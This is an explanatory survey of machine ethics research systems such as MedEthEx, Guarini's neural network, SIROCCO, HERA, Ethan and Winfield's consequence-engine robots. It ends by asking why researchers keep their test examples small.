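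The project's own ethicist agreed with the program on all 28 questions. Without those answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. The other four ethicists gave 44 answers on held-out cases, which are the only outside evidence that the principles generalize. Anderson and Anderson do not report a separate agreement rate for these answers. It could be as low as 61% (27 of 44) if all 17 disagreements were among them, or as high as 100% if none were. Guessing between two actions would give about 50%.

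Still, no question had a majority of the five ethicists disagreeing with the program, and all five agreed with it on 17 questions. The most contested domain was refused treatment, the MedEthEx dilemma. The team had chosen medical ethics in 2006 partly because they thought experts agreed more there than in other areas of applied ethics.

The Andersons expected to improve the result by rewording the questions to reflect the relevant ethical features "more pointedly". An ethicist who reads about a bale of hay may disagree with the program because they think of facts missing from its five numbers, or because they weigh the same facts differently. Rewording would remove some disagreements of the first kind, which would help to separate the two. But in ordinary use nobody rewrites the situation to match the program's features, so a system that depends on such rewriting would do worse outside the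 test.

### Guarini's network and the cases of Jack and Jill

The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained an artificial neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, to label short descriptions as permissible or impermissible. This method produces no readable rule. Particularists reject general moral principles, and Guarini wanted to explore their suggestion that such networks might show how people learn right from wrong without such principles. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (Guarini, 2006), he concluded that a network might classify cases but that reclassifying them was "more problematic".

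*Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes this first experiment. Guarini trained the network on 22 cases, such as one in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, and tested it on another 38. It sorted the new cases relatively well, but it was sensitive to the choice of training cases. If Jack and Jill did not appear in exactly matching roles, the network could pick up a bias for or against one sex. It also could not give reasons for its answers or derive a principle from them, which Guarini thought more fully developed moral agents would need to do.

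For a later version of the network, Guarini used a considerably larger set of 326 cases, 59 for training and 267 for testing. In each case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with one or more of six motives and eight consequences. The network receives the description one phrase at a time and stores its intermediate results in a kind of working memory. It learned much better when Guarini trained it to give a verdict after each part of the description instead of only at the end. Some networks that could not learn the task one way could learn it the other way.

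Some of Guarini's cases come from a debate about abortion. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, kidnappers connect someone to a violinist who needs that person's kidneys and will die if disconnected. Thomson compared this with pregnancy after rape. Many people who would allow the person to disconnect still object to abortion in such a pregnancy, because they see disconnecting as letting die and abortion as killing. Guarini trained his network to give those two answers, without endorsing them. Four training cases involved killing to escape an imposed burden, and four involved letting someone die for the same reason. In testing, the network labeled all 33 killings of this type impermissible and all 33 cases of letting die permissible.

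Guarini then investigated how the network did so. The training set did not include the bare statement that Jack kills Jill, with no motive or consequence, and the network labeled it impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless filler and kept the escape from a burden, the network labeled the case permissible. This suggests that in the network, killing counts against an action, escaping a burden counts in its favor, and killing outweighs escaping a burden when both are present. He argued that even a network without explicit moral rules can be usefully described in terms of general considerations for and against an action.

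In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) also examined a case in which Jill kills Jack to escape a burden much like a difficult pregnancy. The network labeled the killing impermissible, but its internal representation of the case was closer, by a statistical measure of distance, to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones. Guarini offered this as a model of how someone might judge two cases differently, sense that they are alike, and then change their mind about one of them. He acknowledged that another measure of distance might give different results.

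These experiments have far more held-out cases than the Andersons' test, but Guarini built all the cases from the same small stock of names, actions, motives and consequences. The results show that the network learned how his phrases combine, but not how it would handle a motive he had not included, or a story in which someone first has to work out who did what and why. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* objects that systems like Guarini's assume the relevant details are already given.

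Guarini's conclusions did not require much more than that. He called the network a "crude, simplistic, toy-like approximation" of quick, unreflective moral classification, and used it to argue about similarity and moral reasons. The network's small size helps here because someone can take it apart. To examine whether killing can have a fixed direction of influence in a network, for example, one must be able to replace the word "kills" and see what happens.

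### McLaren's retrieval programs

Bruce McLaren worked with material other people had produced for their own purposes. His first program, Truth-Teller, compares two cases about whether to tell someone the truth and lists their morally relevant similarities and differences. It distinguishes reasons of principle from altruistic ones, and takes into account people's roles and how serious the consequences are. Five professional ethicists scored its comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases.

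SIROCCO, his second program, deals with professional ethics in engineering, where the supply of cases is much larger. The American engineers' society NSPE created a Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to give opinions on how its code of ethics applies to specific cases, and the board has now issued more than 650. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, starts from the premise that a code's principles are too abstract to deduce answers from. A rule that engineers must protect the public does not specify which facts about a bridge or a boiler make it apply. Experts make that connection when they explain their decisions, and a collection of such explanations gradually shows what the principle means in practice.

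GenEth compresses its cases into a short rule. SIROCCO keeps the cases, along with the experts' links between facts and principles, and uses them to find principles and past cases that may be relevant to a new problem. Neither SIROCCO nor Truth-Teller decides what anyone should do. Wallach compared what these two programs do to the research a lawyer might do before giving advice, and noted that they represent cases so differently that they cannot easily work together.

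McLaren tested SIROCCO on a large set of professional ethics cases, in a way that could have shown his idea to be wrong. When he removed the information about how experts had linked principles to facts, the program became worse at predicting which principles and cases were relevant, which shows that the experts' links contributed to the result. SIROCCO also did better than a program that simply searched the full text of the cases, so its extra machinery was worth having at the time. MedEthEx and GenEth had no comparable tests against a simpler method.

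SIROCCO's task was also easier to score. Whether a past case is relevant to a new one is a narrower question than what an engineer ought to do, and experts may agree on which cases are relevant even when they disagree about what the engineer should do. McLaren could use a larger and more realistic collection of cases partly because he left the moral verdict to people.

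## What have robots, logic programs and simulated agents shown in small worlds?

McLaren's programs left the moral verdict to an engineer, and MedEthEx only advised a health worker. Other researchers built systems that choose an action themselves, and some ran them on robots. They tested these systems in worlds so small that a reader can recompute many of the choices by hand and see how much of the behavior comes from the general method and how much from a single line of the encoding.

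### The principle of double effect in HERA

HERA, the system that represents actions and consequences as a causal graph, applies several ethical principles to the same situation. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) gives three reasons for including more than one. More people are likely to accept an action that several principles permit, a robot can hesitate and ask a person when the principles disagree, and different robots can have different moral outlooks. Their robot, IMMANUEL, uses HERA to explain ethical decisions to people.

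In HERA's version of the trolley problem, a₁ stands for throwing the switch. Two equations give the consequences:

- c₁ := a₁ (the one person dies if someone throws the switch)
- c₂ := ¬a₁ (the five die if nobody does)

Lindner and colleagues gave the deaths c₁ and c₂ utilities of −1 and −5, or +1 and +5 if they do not happen. They also specified that the intention behind throwing the switch is to prevent c₂. The utilitarian principle permits the option with the highest total utility. Throwing the switch totals −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining totals 1 − 5 = −4, so the principle permits only throwing it.

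Throwing the switch meets most of the conditions of the principle of double effect. The model gives the act itself no negative value, the only intended consequence is that the five survive, and the direct consequences have a total value of 4. The remaining question is whether the one person's death is a means to saving the five.

To check whether the bad consequence is a means to the good one, the program sets the bad consequence to false, leaves the action in place and recomputes everything else. If the good consequence disappears, the bad one was a means to it. In the trolley model, setting c₁ to false doesn't change c₂, which depends only on a₁. The five survive whether or not the one dies, so the principle permits throwing the switch.

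Lindner and colleagues ran HERA on two more dilemmas. In one, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard, which would save the other three. In the other, a care robot tells the elderly Mr. Smith that it will go to the junkyard if he does not exercise. This is a lie, but he exercises and his health improves. They also tried a Pareto principle, which forbids an option only if an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none.

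| Principle | Throw the switch / refrain | Throw the man overboard / refrain | Lie / refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted / forbidden | Permitted / forbidden | Permitted / forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted / not applicable | Permitted / not applicable | Forbidden / not applicable |
| Pareto | Permitted / permitted | Permitted / forbidden | Permitted / permitted |

Double effect does not apply to refraining because the modelers gave refraining no direct consequences. It forbids the lie because Mr. Smith's false belief, which has a utility of −1, gets him to exercise. The verdict on the boat is more surprising, since throwing someone overboard looks a lot like pushing a bystander off a bridge. But in the model the biggest person drowns whatever the crew does, so by HERA's definition his death is not a direct consequence of throwing him overboard.

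The following variation is not from Lindner and colleagues. Suppose the man is holding the only life ring, so he would survive a sinking, but he would drown if the crew threw him out without it. Let c₂ be his death and c₃ the deaths of the other three. One author could write c₃ := ¬a₁, meaning that the three die unless the crew throws him out. HERA would then permit throwing him out, because the three survive even when the program forces c₂ to be false, and the total of −1 + 3 is positive. Another could write c₃ := ¬c₂, meaning that the three die unless he does. HERA would then forbid it, because his death is the means of saving them.

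Both encodings predict the same deaths for each option and differ only on what would happen if the crew threw him out and he survived. The first is more accurate, since saving the boat only requires removing his weight, but it gives the verdict that many defenders of the principle would reject.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a different test for whether one effect is a means to another. They delete every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in one effect and check whether the other effect still follows. If someone throws a stone at a window, it no longer follows that the window breaks once the statements about the stone are deleted, so the throw was a means to the breakage. They concede that this definition is "far from perfect" and becomes less intuitive when both events involve the same object. They also want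 the agent to prefer not to have to act, but they left this condition out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what might have been.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord nevertheless write that their method could check a system of any design, including a neural network, as long as the system exposes a few parameters. The formal conditions refer to the utility of each effect and the agent's intentions, and it is far from obvious how to get either from a neural network.

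### Ranked concerns for an unmanned aircraft

HERA needs a number for how good or bad each consequence is, while Ethan, the agent with the ranked principles, needs only the ranking. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues presented Ethan, which controls an unmanned aircraft, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). Its ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, which also apply to human pilots, and its designers assume that these plans are ethical. Ethical reasoning starts only when Ethan has no plan or its plan has failed. Ethan then gets new plans from a separate planner, each labeled with the ethical concerns it might violate, and picks the least bad one.

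The designers based their three scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one of them, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner returns three options:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot rule (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
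| Field with people | People (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

Ethan compares plans by their most serious concerns first. The field with people is the worst option because it is the only one with a concern of rank 5. The other two tie at rank 4, but the power lines also involve a concern of rank 3, so Ethan picks the road. The program considers only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how likely or how severe the violation would be. If the road were blocked, it would choose the power lines over the field with people, even if the field were very large and had only one person at the far end.

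Dennis and colleagues used model checking on a scenario in which an intruder aircraft approaches an unmanned aircraft head-on. The unmanned aircraft turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers a left turn, a return to base and an emergency landing. The model checker checked every case in which the intruder might appear or disappear and each plan might work or fail. It proved four properties, one for each ethical concern, which together establish that if the agent's chosen plan violates a concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious.

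The proof is useful, even though three plans are easy to rank by hand, because it covers the program that ranks them, including how it responds when the situation changes halfway through. But the proof does not verify the ranks or the labels, which the team wrote by hand, using stand-ins for a real planner.

Such a proof could easily miss a mistake in the ranks. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. The aircraft can turn left into runway lights, turn right toward a member of staff, or continue toward a manned aircraft. According to the text, Ethan turns left. The code printed beside it has the four ranks in reverse order, probably because of an error in the listing. With those ranks, Ethan's rule would send the aircraft toward the manned one, and the model checker could still prove that Ethan had followed its ranking.

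Each of the four proofs took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer and covered 54 states. Dennis and colleagues left open how well the method would scale. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* reports that verifying four properties of a later version of Ethan, described in a 2016 article, took four days. This is more than 3,000 times as long as the four earlier proofs combined, though the two models may have differed in several ways. *Landscape* also objects that the method assumes a single foreseen context and a single applicable plan. Ethan's designers did assume that they knew every context in advance, but the system's purpose is to choose among several plans.

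Dennis and Fisher, two of the designers, later reviewed the field's working systems in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). They found that case studies of Ethan, GenEth and the "ethical governors" developed for military and care robots all relied on very simple ways of gathering facts, or on an "oracle" that supplied them. They called the gathering of facts a particularly under-explored part of the problem.

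### Cake or Death and the Burning Room

A reinforcement learner might depend less on its designers' input, because it can learn some of what people value. David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman proposed such an agent in 2016 and tried it on two dilemmas. In their model, a partially observable Markov decision process, the ethical principle is a utility function that the agent cannot observe directly. The agent knows the possible states of the world, the available actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected reward given what it can observe.

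The first dilemma, Cake or Death, comes from Stuart Armstrong. A robot can bake a cake or kill, and does not know which is right. The numbers below are chosen here for illustration. The robot considers two hidden states equally likely, one in which baking is right and one in which killing is right. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask someone first. Each cake or death earns one point if that kind of action is right and nothing if it is not.

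| Action | Reward if baking is right | Reward if killing is right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake one cake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill three people | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The robot asks, learns that baking is right, and bakes. But if asking reduced its reward by more than half a point, for instance because of the delay, it would kill three people without asking. Charisi and colleagues call Cake or Death trivial as a question in moral philosophy. People do not need to work out the value of asking, because they do not start with a 50% chance that killing is right. Charisi and colleagues think the hard question is which of these common-sense judgments a machine must have from the start. The designer's moral judgments enter this example through the starting probabilities, the rewards and the choice of whom the robot asks.

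In the Burning Room, a robot has to decide whether to sacrifice itself to save an object, without knowing how much the owner values the object compared with the robot. Suppose the robot is worth 5 to the owner, the object is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1, and going in always saves the object and destroys the robot. Going in without asking then has an expected value of ½(10 − 5) + ½(1 − 5) = 0.5, slightly better than the 0 from staying out. If the robot asks first, it goes in only if the object is worth 10, and the expected value rises to ½(10 − 5) = 2.5. Asking is therefore worthwhile unless the delay reduces the expected value by more than 2.

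Here the robot learns how much a particular owner cares about a particular object, which its designer could not have known. That is a better use of learning than asking whether murder is wrong. But the designer has still decided that only the owner's valuations count. If the fire also endangered a neighbor, the robot could not take this into account unless someone added the neighbor to the model.

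### Robots that simulate consequences

HERA and Ethan depend on someone else to predict what each action would lead to. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that makes these predictions itself. The robot, a small mobile model called an e-puck, was equipped with a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings while the robot moves. For each action the robot might take next, the engine predicts what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby.

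They explain the idea with a robot and a person who are both approaching a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision, and 10 a fall into the hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because bumping into the person keeps them out of the hole.

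In the experiment, the hole was a 60-centimeter square in an arena measuring 220 by 180 centimeters. It existed only in software, and the researchers gave the ethical robot, A, the hole's location. A second e-puck, H, stood in for the person and could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole. An external tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulation about 600 times faster than real time. Every half second, the engine could therefore simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to predict the next 10 seconds for each of 30 possible actions.

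With 30 actions, the researchers needed to calculate the scores automatically, so they replaced the simple rule with a sum of attractions. One drew A toward its goal, and a stronger one drew it toward any robot in danger.

A avoided the hole every time it ran alone. When the researchers sent H toward the hole, A rescued it in every run by leaving its own route and getting in H's way so that H turned aside. A then continued to its goal. The engine predicted that H would move in a straight line at constant speed, which was not quite true, but it corrected the error by making a new prediction every half second.

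Winfield and colleagues called A "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* similarly says that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, consequences, which is much less than being able to choose the right action all things considered.

### Asimov's laws on two humanoid robots

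The next version of the design added obedience. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used two small humanoid NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 meter arena. One had an "ethical layer" that simulated the robot's options, and the other stood in for a human. Two small tables marked possible destinations, and the researchers designated one as dangerous. The stand-in could give a spoken order to go to either table.

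The robot was supposed to follow Asimov's three laws: protect humans, obey them unless this would harm a human, and protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Vanderelst and Winfield tested the order of priority in four experiments, using the same code each time:

| Stand-in's behavior | Robot's initial goal or order | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still, gives no order | Go to the dangerous table | Went to the safe table |
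| Stands still, gives an order | Go to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| Walks toward the dangerous table | Go to the safe table | Stopped the stand-in, then went to the safe table |
| Gives an order, then walks toward the dangerous table | Go to the safe table | Stopped the stand-in, then obeyed |

For each option, the robot calculated the stand-in's future safety as

1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

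where d is the predicted distance in meters between the stand-in and the dangerous table. At 25 centimeters this comes to 0.5, and it passes 0.75 at about 36 centimeters. If the result was 0.75 or less, the robot ignored its own safety and any orders, and scored the option only by the stand-in's safety. Above 0.75, it considered its own safety and whether the option followed an order. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants in the formula arbitrarily and report that others gave similar results.

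They plotted five trials per experiment, and the robot behaved as the laws required. The conditions were favorable. The robot could walk at 8 centimeters per second and the stand-in at only 3, which made interception easier. In the robot's model, a human walks in a straight line and stops within half a meter of the robot, and the researchers had programmed the stand-in to do the same. A real person might walk around the robot.

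Vanderelst and Winfield recognized that modeling humans was probably the hardest part of the design, but thought a simple model could be enough for a robot with a limited job. They used Asimov's laws only for the demonstration and gave them no special status. *Landscape* adds that the robot's ethics are fragile, because even a typo in the scoring code could reverse its priorities, much as reversing the ranks would in Ethan.

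*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), a later paper on the same line of research, describes the e-puck and NAO experiments as demonstrating "simple ethical decisions" that keep a stand-in for a human from harm. This description is fair for the trials with one person in danger.

### One robot and two people

The e-puck team also ran a trial with two. As Winfield (2014) recalled in a blog post with the same title as the paper, they had already started writing up their results but wanted something more than "we built it and it works just fine". They added a third robot as a second person, and started both stand-ins at the same distance from the hole, heading toward it. Over 33 runs, the ethical robot did much worse than before:

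| People rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

The robot had enough time to rescue at least one person. Videos of the failures showed it starting toward one, detecting the other, and turning back, until it was too late to save either. Winfield called this "dithering". The successes were partly luck, because no two runs had exactly the same starting positions and times. Sometimes the engine detected danger to one person first, and the robot got far enough to complete that rescue. In three runs it then had just enough time to rescue the other.

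The cause was probably that the engine started afresh every half second. This had made the one-person rescues so reliable, because the engine could correct its errors about where H was going, but it also meant that the engine kept no record of which rescue the robot had begun. The missing record caused no problem when only one person was in danger, but when there were two, nothing in the design made the robot finish the rescue it had started.

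Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two people because they thought such a rule should come from ethics, not engineering. That is reasonable for the choice of person, but the robot also needed to stick to its choice, and few ethicists would object to that. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already suggested a solution in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot faced with two equal harms picks one at random and does not reconsider.

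A simpler model of the same scenario did not reveal this fault. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine for a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, each of the two people had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole. The robot could reach any square in one step, so it could not lose time by changing direction.

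The robot in the grid had a different problem. It looked only one action ahead, so it could not anticipate that a harmless move would make a later rescue impossible. Model checking proved that neither person would fall into the hole if the robot knew of the danger and had a safe path to them. It could not prove that nobody would ever fall in, and a further calculation found that the second person did so with probability 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, close to its goal, which left the hole between it and the second person.

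The NAO robot does have a safeguard against needless switching. Its ethical layer enforces the best option only if it scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. Vanderelst and Winfield added this margin to deal with noise in the scores. None of their four experiments included a second person, and the margin might not have stopped the dithering if one had. With two people in equal danger, the two rescues could score almost the same, and the ethical layer would then enforce neither.

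## Why do researchers keep building small systems?

Most of the systems described so far deal with a few options and facts, and researchers were still publishing examples of that size in 2024. They keep building small systems partly because moral questions are contested, hard to describe to a machine and risky to try out on people. Other reasons lie in how researchers organize their work, including what they need from one another, what they can publish and who wants the results. The sociologist Richard Whitley distinguished the intellectual from the social organization of the sciences in 1984, and *Social organization of knowledge* adds that the relation between the two probably varies by discipline.

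The researchers who surveyed the field did not ask builders why they used small examples. The closest evidence comes from interviews that Franziska Poszler conducted with twelve experts in philosophy, AI and cognitive science between November 2022 and February 2023. They appear in her doctoral thesis, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024), and in an article, *Formalizing ethical principles within AI systems* (Poszler, Portmann and Lütge, 2024). She asked about reasons for and against programming ethical principles into machines, so the size of prototypes came up only in passing. Her counts show how many experts raised a point, but others may have agreed with it without raising it. All twelve were researchers, so what they said about companies is second-hand.

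### Contested answers, hand-made input and risky trials

Eight of the twelve experts said that there is no agreed truth about which ethical principles to program. Testing a system requires right answers to compare its output against, and Tolmeijer and colleagues find a problem with every source of them. Ordinary people's opinions differ between cultures, and even broad agreement can be wrong, as it once was about slavery. Ethicists disagree about fundamental questions. The law doesn't cover much of everyday morality, including most lies. Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing cases on which experts already agree. The MedEthEx team, for example, picked medical ethics partly because they thought experts agreed more there than elsewhere.

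Disagreement gives researchers a reason to choose uncontroversial cases, but those cases need not be small. Tolmeijer and colleagues themselves point out that experts and lay people largely agree about what to do in ordinary situations. A researcher could build a long, detailed example from these situations, such as a month of a care robot's work in which it should never hide a resident's phone or lie about the time. Disagreement also doesn't explain why the trolley problem is popular, since moral theories give different answers to it. A researcher can program the utilitarian answer without everyone agreeing with it, because philosophers worked out long ago what utilitarianism implies about the trolley.

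A better explanation is that people have to encode the cases by hand. About three in four of the systems in the same survey needed a person to prepare each case. Ten of Poszler's experts said that ethics is too complex and too dependent on context for anyone to program all of it, and one said that whatever is programmed simplifies much more complex concepts. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, identifies the underlying technical problem as picking out the ethically relevant information from everything available in a situation. A machine would need to do this both to apply principles and to learn them from cases, and until machines can, researchers have to do it for them.

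The work can grow very quickly as an author adds facts. Suppose an author describes patients by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient is in pain and whether a relative is present. Ten facts make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations, which would take about 17 hours to value by hand at a minute each. Thirty facts make over a billion situations, which would take about 2,000 years. The author could instead give each fact its own value and let the program add them up, which requires only 30 numbers. But the program would then not account for facts that matter only in combination. For example, pain might weaken the case for accepting a refusal only when it clouds the patient's judgment.

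It is well documented that people encode the input. That this keeps examples small is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

Trials with real users are expensive, and mistakes can hurt people. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* gives this as the reason the field relies on dilemmas. Only costly and careful experiments could show that a robot has sound moral principles, so researchers check whether it can resolve a dilemma instead. The same survey describes MedEthEx as a proof of concept that nobody tested with users in its intended setting. Eight of Poszler's experts recommended introducing ethical systems step by step, and one suggested starting with a pilot study and non-urgent decisions. Cost and risk are good explanations for the shortage of field trials, but they do not explain why large simulations, in which nobody can get hurt, are also rare.

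A small example also lets researchers see how a mechanism works. Winfield's team could see their robot turn back and forth between two people because there was almost nothing else in the arena. Guarini could replace the word "kills" and watch his network's output change. Researchers have given similar reasons themselves. The organizers of the 2005 symposium, for instance, recalled deliberately keeping its scope modest. Being able to see the mechanism is a reason to build a small example first, but it does not explain why so few researchers went on to build a larger one.

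### How fast the computation grows

A computer may also be unable to handle a larger problem even if someone has encoded it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines which moral problems a computer could solve efficiently.

Stenseke introduces the subject with a salad bar. A customer who rates each ingredient separately can choose quickly, but ingredients that taste good alone, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, may be awful together. To be sure of the best salad, the customer has to consider every combination, and 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 of them. Actions can interact in the same way. A care robot might promise a resident not to tell anyone about a missed pill, or it might phone the resident's daughter about it. Either could be acceptable, but doing both would break the promise.

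In the simplest version of the moral problem, the program can look up the value of any plan instantly. Choosing the best of n single actions then takes n look-ups. If a plan may contain one or two actions, the number of plans grows roughly with the square of n, so ten actions make 55 plans. If a plan may contain any number of the actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans, and more if their order matters. Four actions make 15 plans without regard to order and 64 with it. For ten actions, the numbers are 1,023 and 9,864,100. A computer that checked a billion plans per second, ignoring order, would take this long:

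| Possible actions | Plans | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | A millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 million billion | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2 billion billion | 37 years |

Stenseke's preprint gives 37 billion years for 60, but that is the time at one plan per second.

Real programs can't look up the value of a plan, so they have to predict consequences, reason about other agents or learn from data. Stenseke collects existing results about all of these tasks. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. Most of the problems in the collection are probably not tractable, though the certainty varies by problem because some of the results rest on unproved assumptions. The best known is P ≠ NP, which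 states that for some problems a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time but cannot find one that quickly.

| Problem | Result | Unproved assumption needed to rule out a polynomial-time program |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best plan when the values follow no pattern | Requires checking all 2ⁿ − 1 plans | None |
| Finding the most probable explanation of some evidence | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
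| Choosing actions with incomplete information for a limited time | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE, which is true if P ≠ NP |
| Reasoning about what several agents know and what is common knowledge among them | EXPTIME-complete | None |
| Choosing actions with incomplete information for an unlimited time | Undecidable: no program solves every case | None |

The third and fifth problems use the same kind of model as the reinforcement learner that faced Cake or Death.

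None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI system refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). P versus NP remains open. The refutation does affect one explanation in Stenseke's preprint, which describes problems outside polynomial time as ones whose running time grows exponentially or faster. P ≠ NP never implied this, because there are growth rates in between, such as 2 to the power of √n. The description is now known to be wrong for 3-SAT, since Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that takes less than exponential time. An NP-complete moral problem may therefore be somewhat less hopeless than the preprint suggests, even if no polynomial-time program exists.

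Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines, which would find the best answer in every case, are impossible. This doesn't rule out a machine that finds good answers in most cases, which is as much as anyone expects of people. Accepting approximate answers makes some hard problems tractable, but not all. Even approximating the most probable explanation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Stenseke also grants that these limits matter little if the input is sure to stay small.

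### Did faster computers lead to larger examples?

Researchers stopped well before 50 or 60 interacting facts, the point where complexity could explain stopping. An ordinary computer can go through a billion simple combinations in seconds. HERA's trolley model has three yes-or-no variables, one for the switch and two for the deaths. The proofs about the first version of Ethan, the agent that controls an unmanned aircraft, covered 54 states.

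If computing power had been the main limit, the examples in logic-based work should have grown as computers got faster. In an exhaustive search, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more interacting facts in the same time, but that increase would be easy to notice in an example that began with three.

In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues used formal logic to build ethical governors, which are modules that allow or block a system's planned actions. According to *Landscape*, the work had problems with speed, and even simple contradictions between rules and situations made it hard to guarantee how the system would behave. Faster computers help with the first problem but not the second. In 2017, HERA's designers demonstrated it on a trolley, a sinking boat and a care robot's lie. Logic-based papers in 2020 and 2024 still used the trolley problem. No survey has measured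 the size of examples over time, so these are only illustrations, but they show none of the growth that the explanation predicts.

McLaren's SIROCCO is evidence against the idea that limited computing power keeps these systems small. He tested the program on a large set of engineering cases in 2003, when computers were far slower than the ones HERA's designers had. He had the advantage of ready-made cases and a task that did not require a moral verdict.

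Computing power did limit verification. Checking four properties of a later version of Ethan took four days, which gave its designers a good reason to keep the model small. For most other systems, the author's time was probably a much tighter limit than computing power.

### Whitley's scheme and the separate clusters

The cost of encoding still leaves a question open. Researchers in other fields also face tedious preparation, and they sometimes share the work by building a common dataset or reusing one another's code. Whitley's scheme helps to describe why this may be harder in machine ethics. It compares sciences on four dimensions. Two concern uncertainty about the task, and two concern how much researchers depend on one another. Tolmeijer and colleagues rate machine ethics on each:

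| Dimension | What it measures | Rating | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical task uncertainty | How unclear it is which methods to use and what results mean | High | Methods vary, and so do interpretations of the results |
| Strategic task uncertainty | How much researchers disagree about which problems matter | High | Some care about theory and others about implementation, and they favor different ethical theories |
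| Strategic dependence | How much researchers need to convince colleagues that their problem and approach are important | High | With so much disagreement, reputation depends heavily on approval by peers |
| Functional dependence | How much researchers need to use colleagues' results, ideas and procedures | Medium | Nobody needs expensive equipment, but researchers rely on others' results and acceptance |

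They write that the field scores highly on all four dimensions, although they rate the last, functional dependence, as only medium. Even that seems too high, because the same survey found that authors rarely share code and have no common tasks, so a researcher can write a publishable paper without using anyone else's system. If functional dependence is in fact low, that helps explain why so many teams built their systems from scratch.

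Tolmeijer and colleagues also take the term "polycentric oligarchy" from Whitley's theory. It describes a field with several independent clusters of scholars, who confirm one another's assumptions within their cluster and communicate little with clusters that hold very different views. Tolmeijer and colleagues see signs of three clusters in machine ethics, whose members work on norms among many agents, translate ethical theories into logic, or use modern machine learning. They present this as a first impression, and they cite two or three papers for each cluster without counting who cites whom.

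The idea would predict that different groups accept different kinds of evidence, and their data allow a rough check of this. By a tally of their tables, 19 of the 50 systems use only logical reasoning. Eight of those 19 have a proof, and only one, a medical system, has a test against an outside standard. Among the other 31, 15 have a test and two have a proof, with one self-driving car system counted in both groups. A logic specialist reviewing another logic specialist's paper may well be satisfied with a proof about a tiny example, and nobody in the group would then have a reason to ask for a larger one.

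This pattern fits the idea of separate clusters, but the subject matter could also produce it. It is easier to prove things about a logical system than about a neural network, no matter who reviews the paper. The claim that clusters keep the examples small remains a conjecture.

### Cheap entry, single prototypes and missing customers

Tolmeijer and colleagues write that "anyone with a computer" can add to the field. A newcomer can invent a dilemma, encode it in an afternoon and have a prototype to present. This ease of entry explains why there are many small prototypes, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a larger one.

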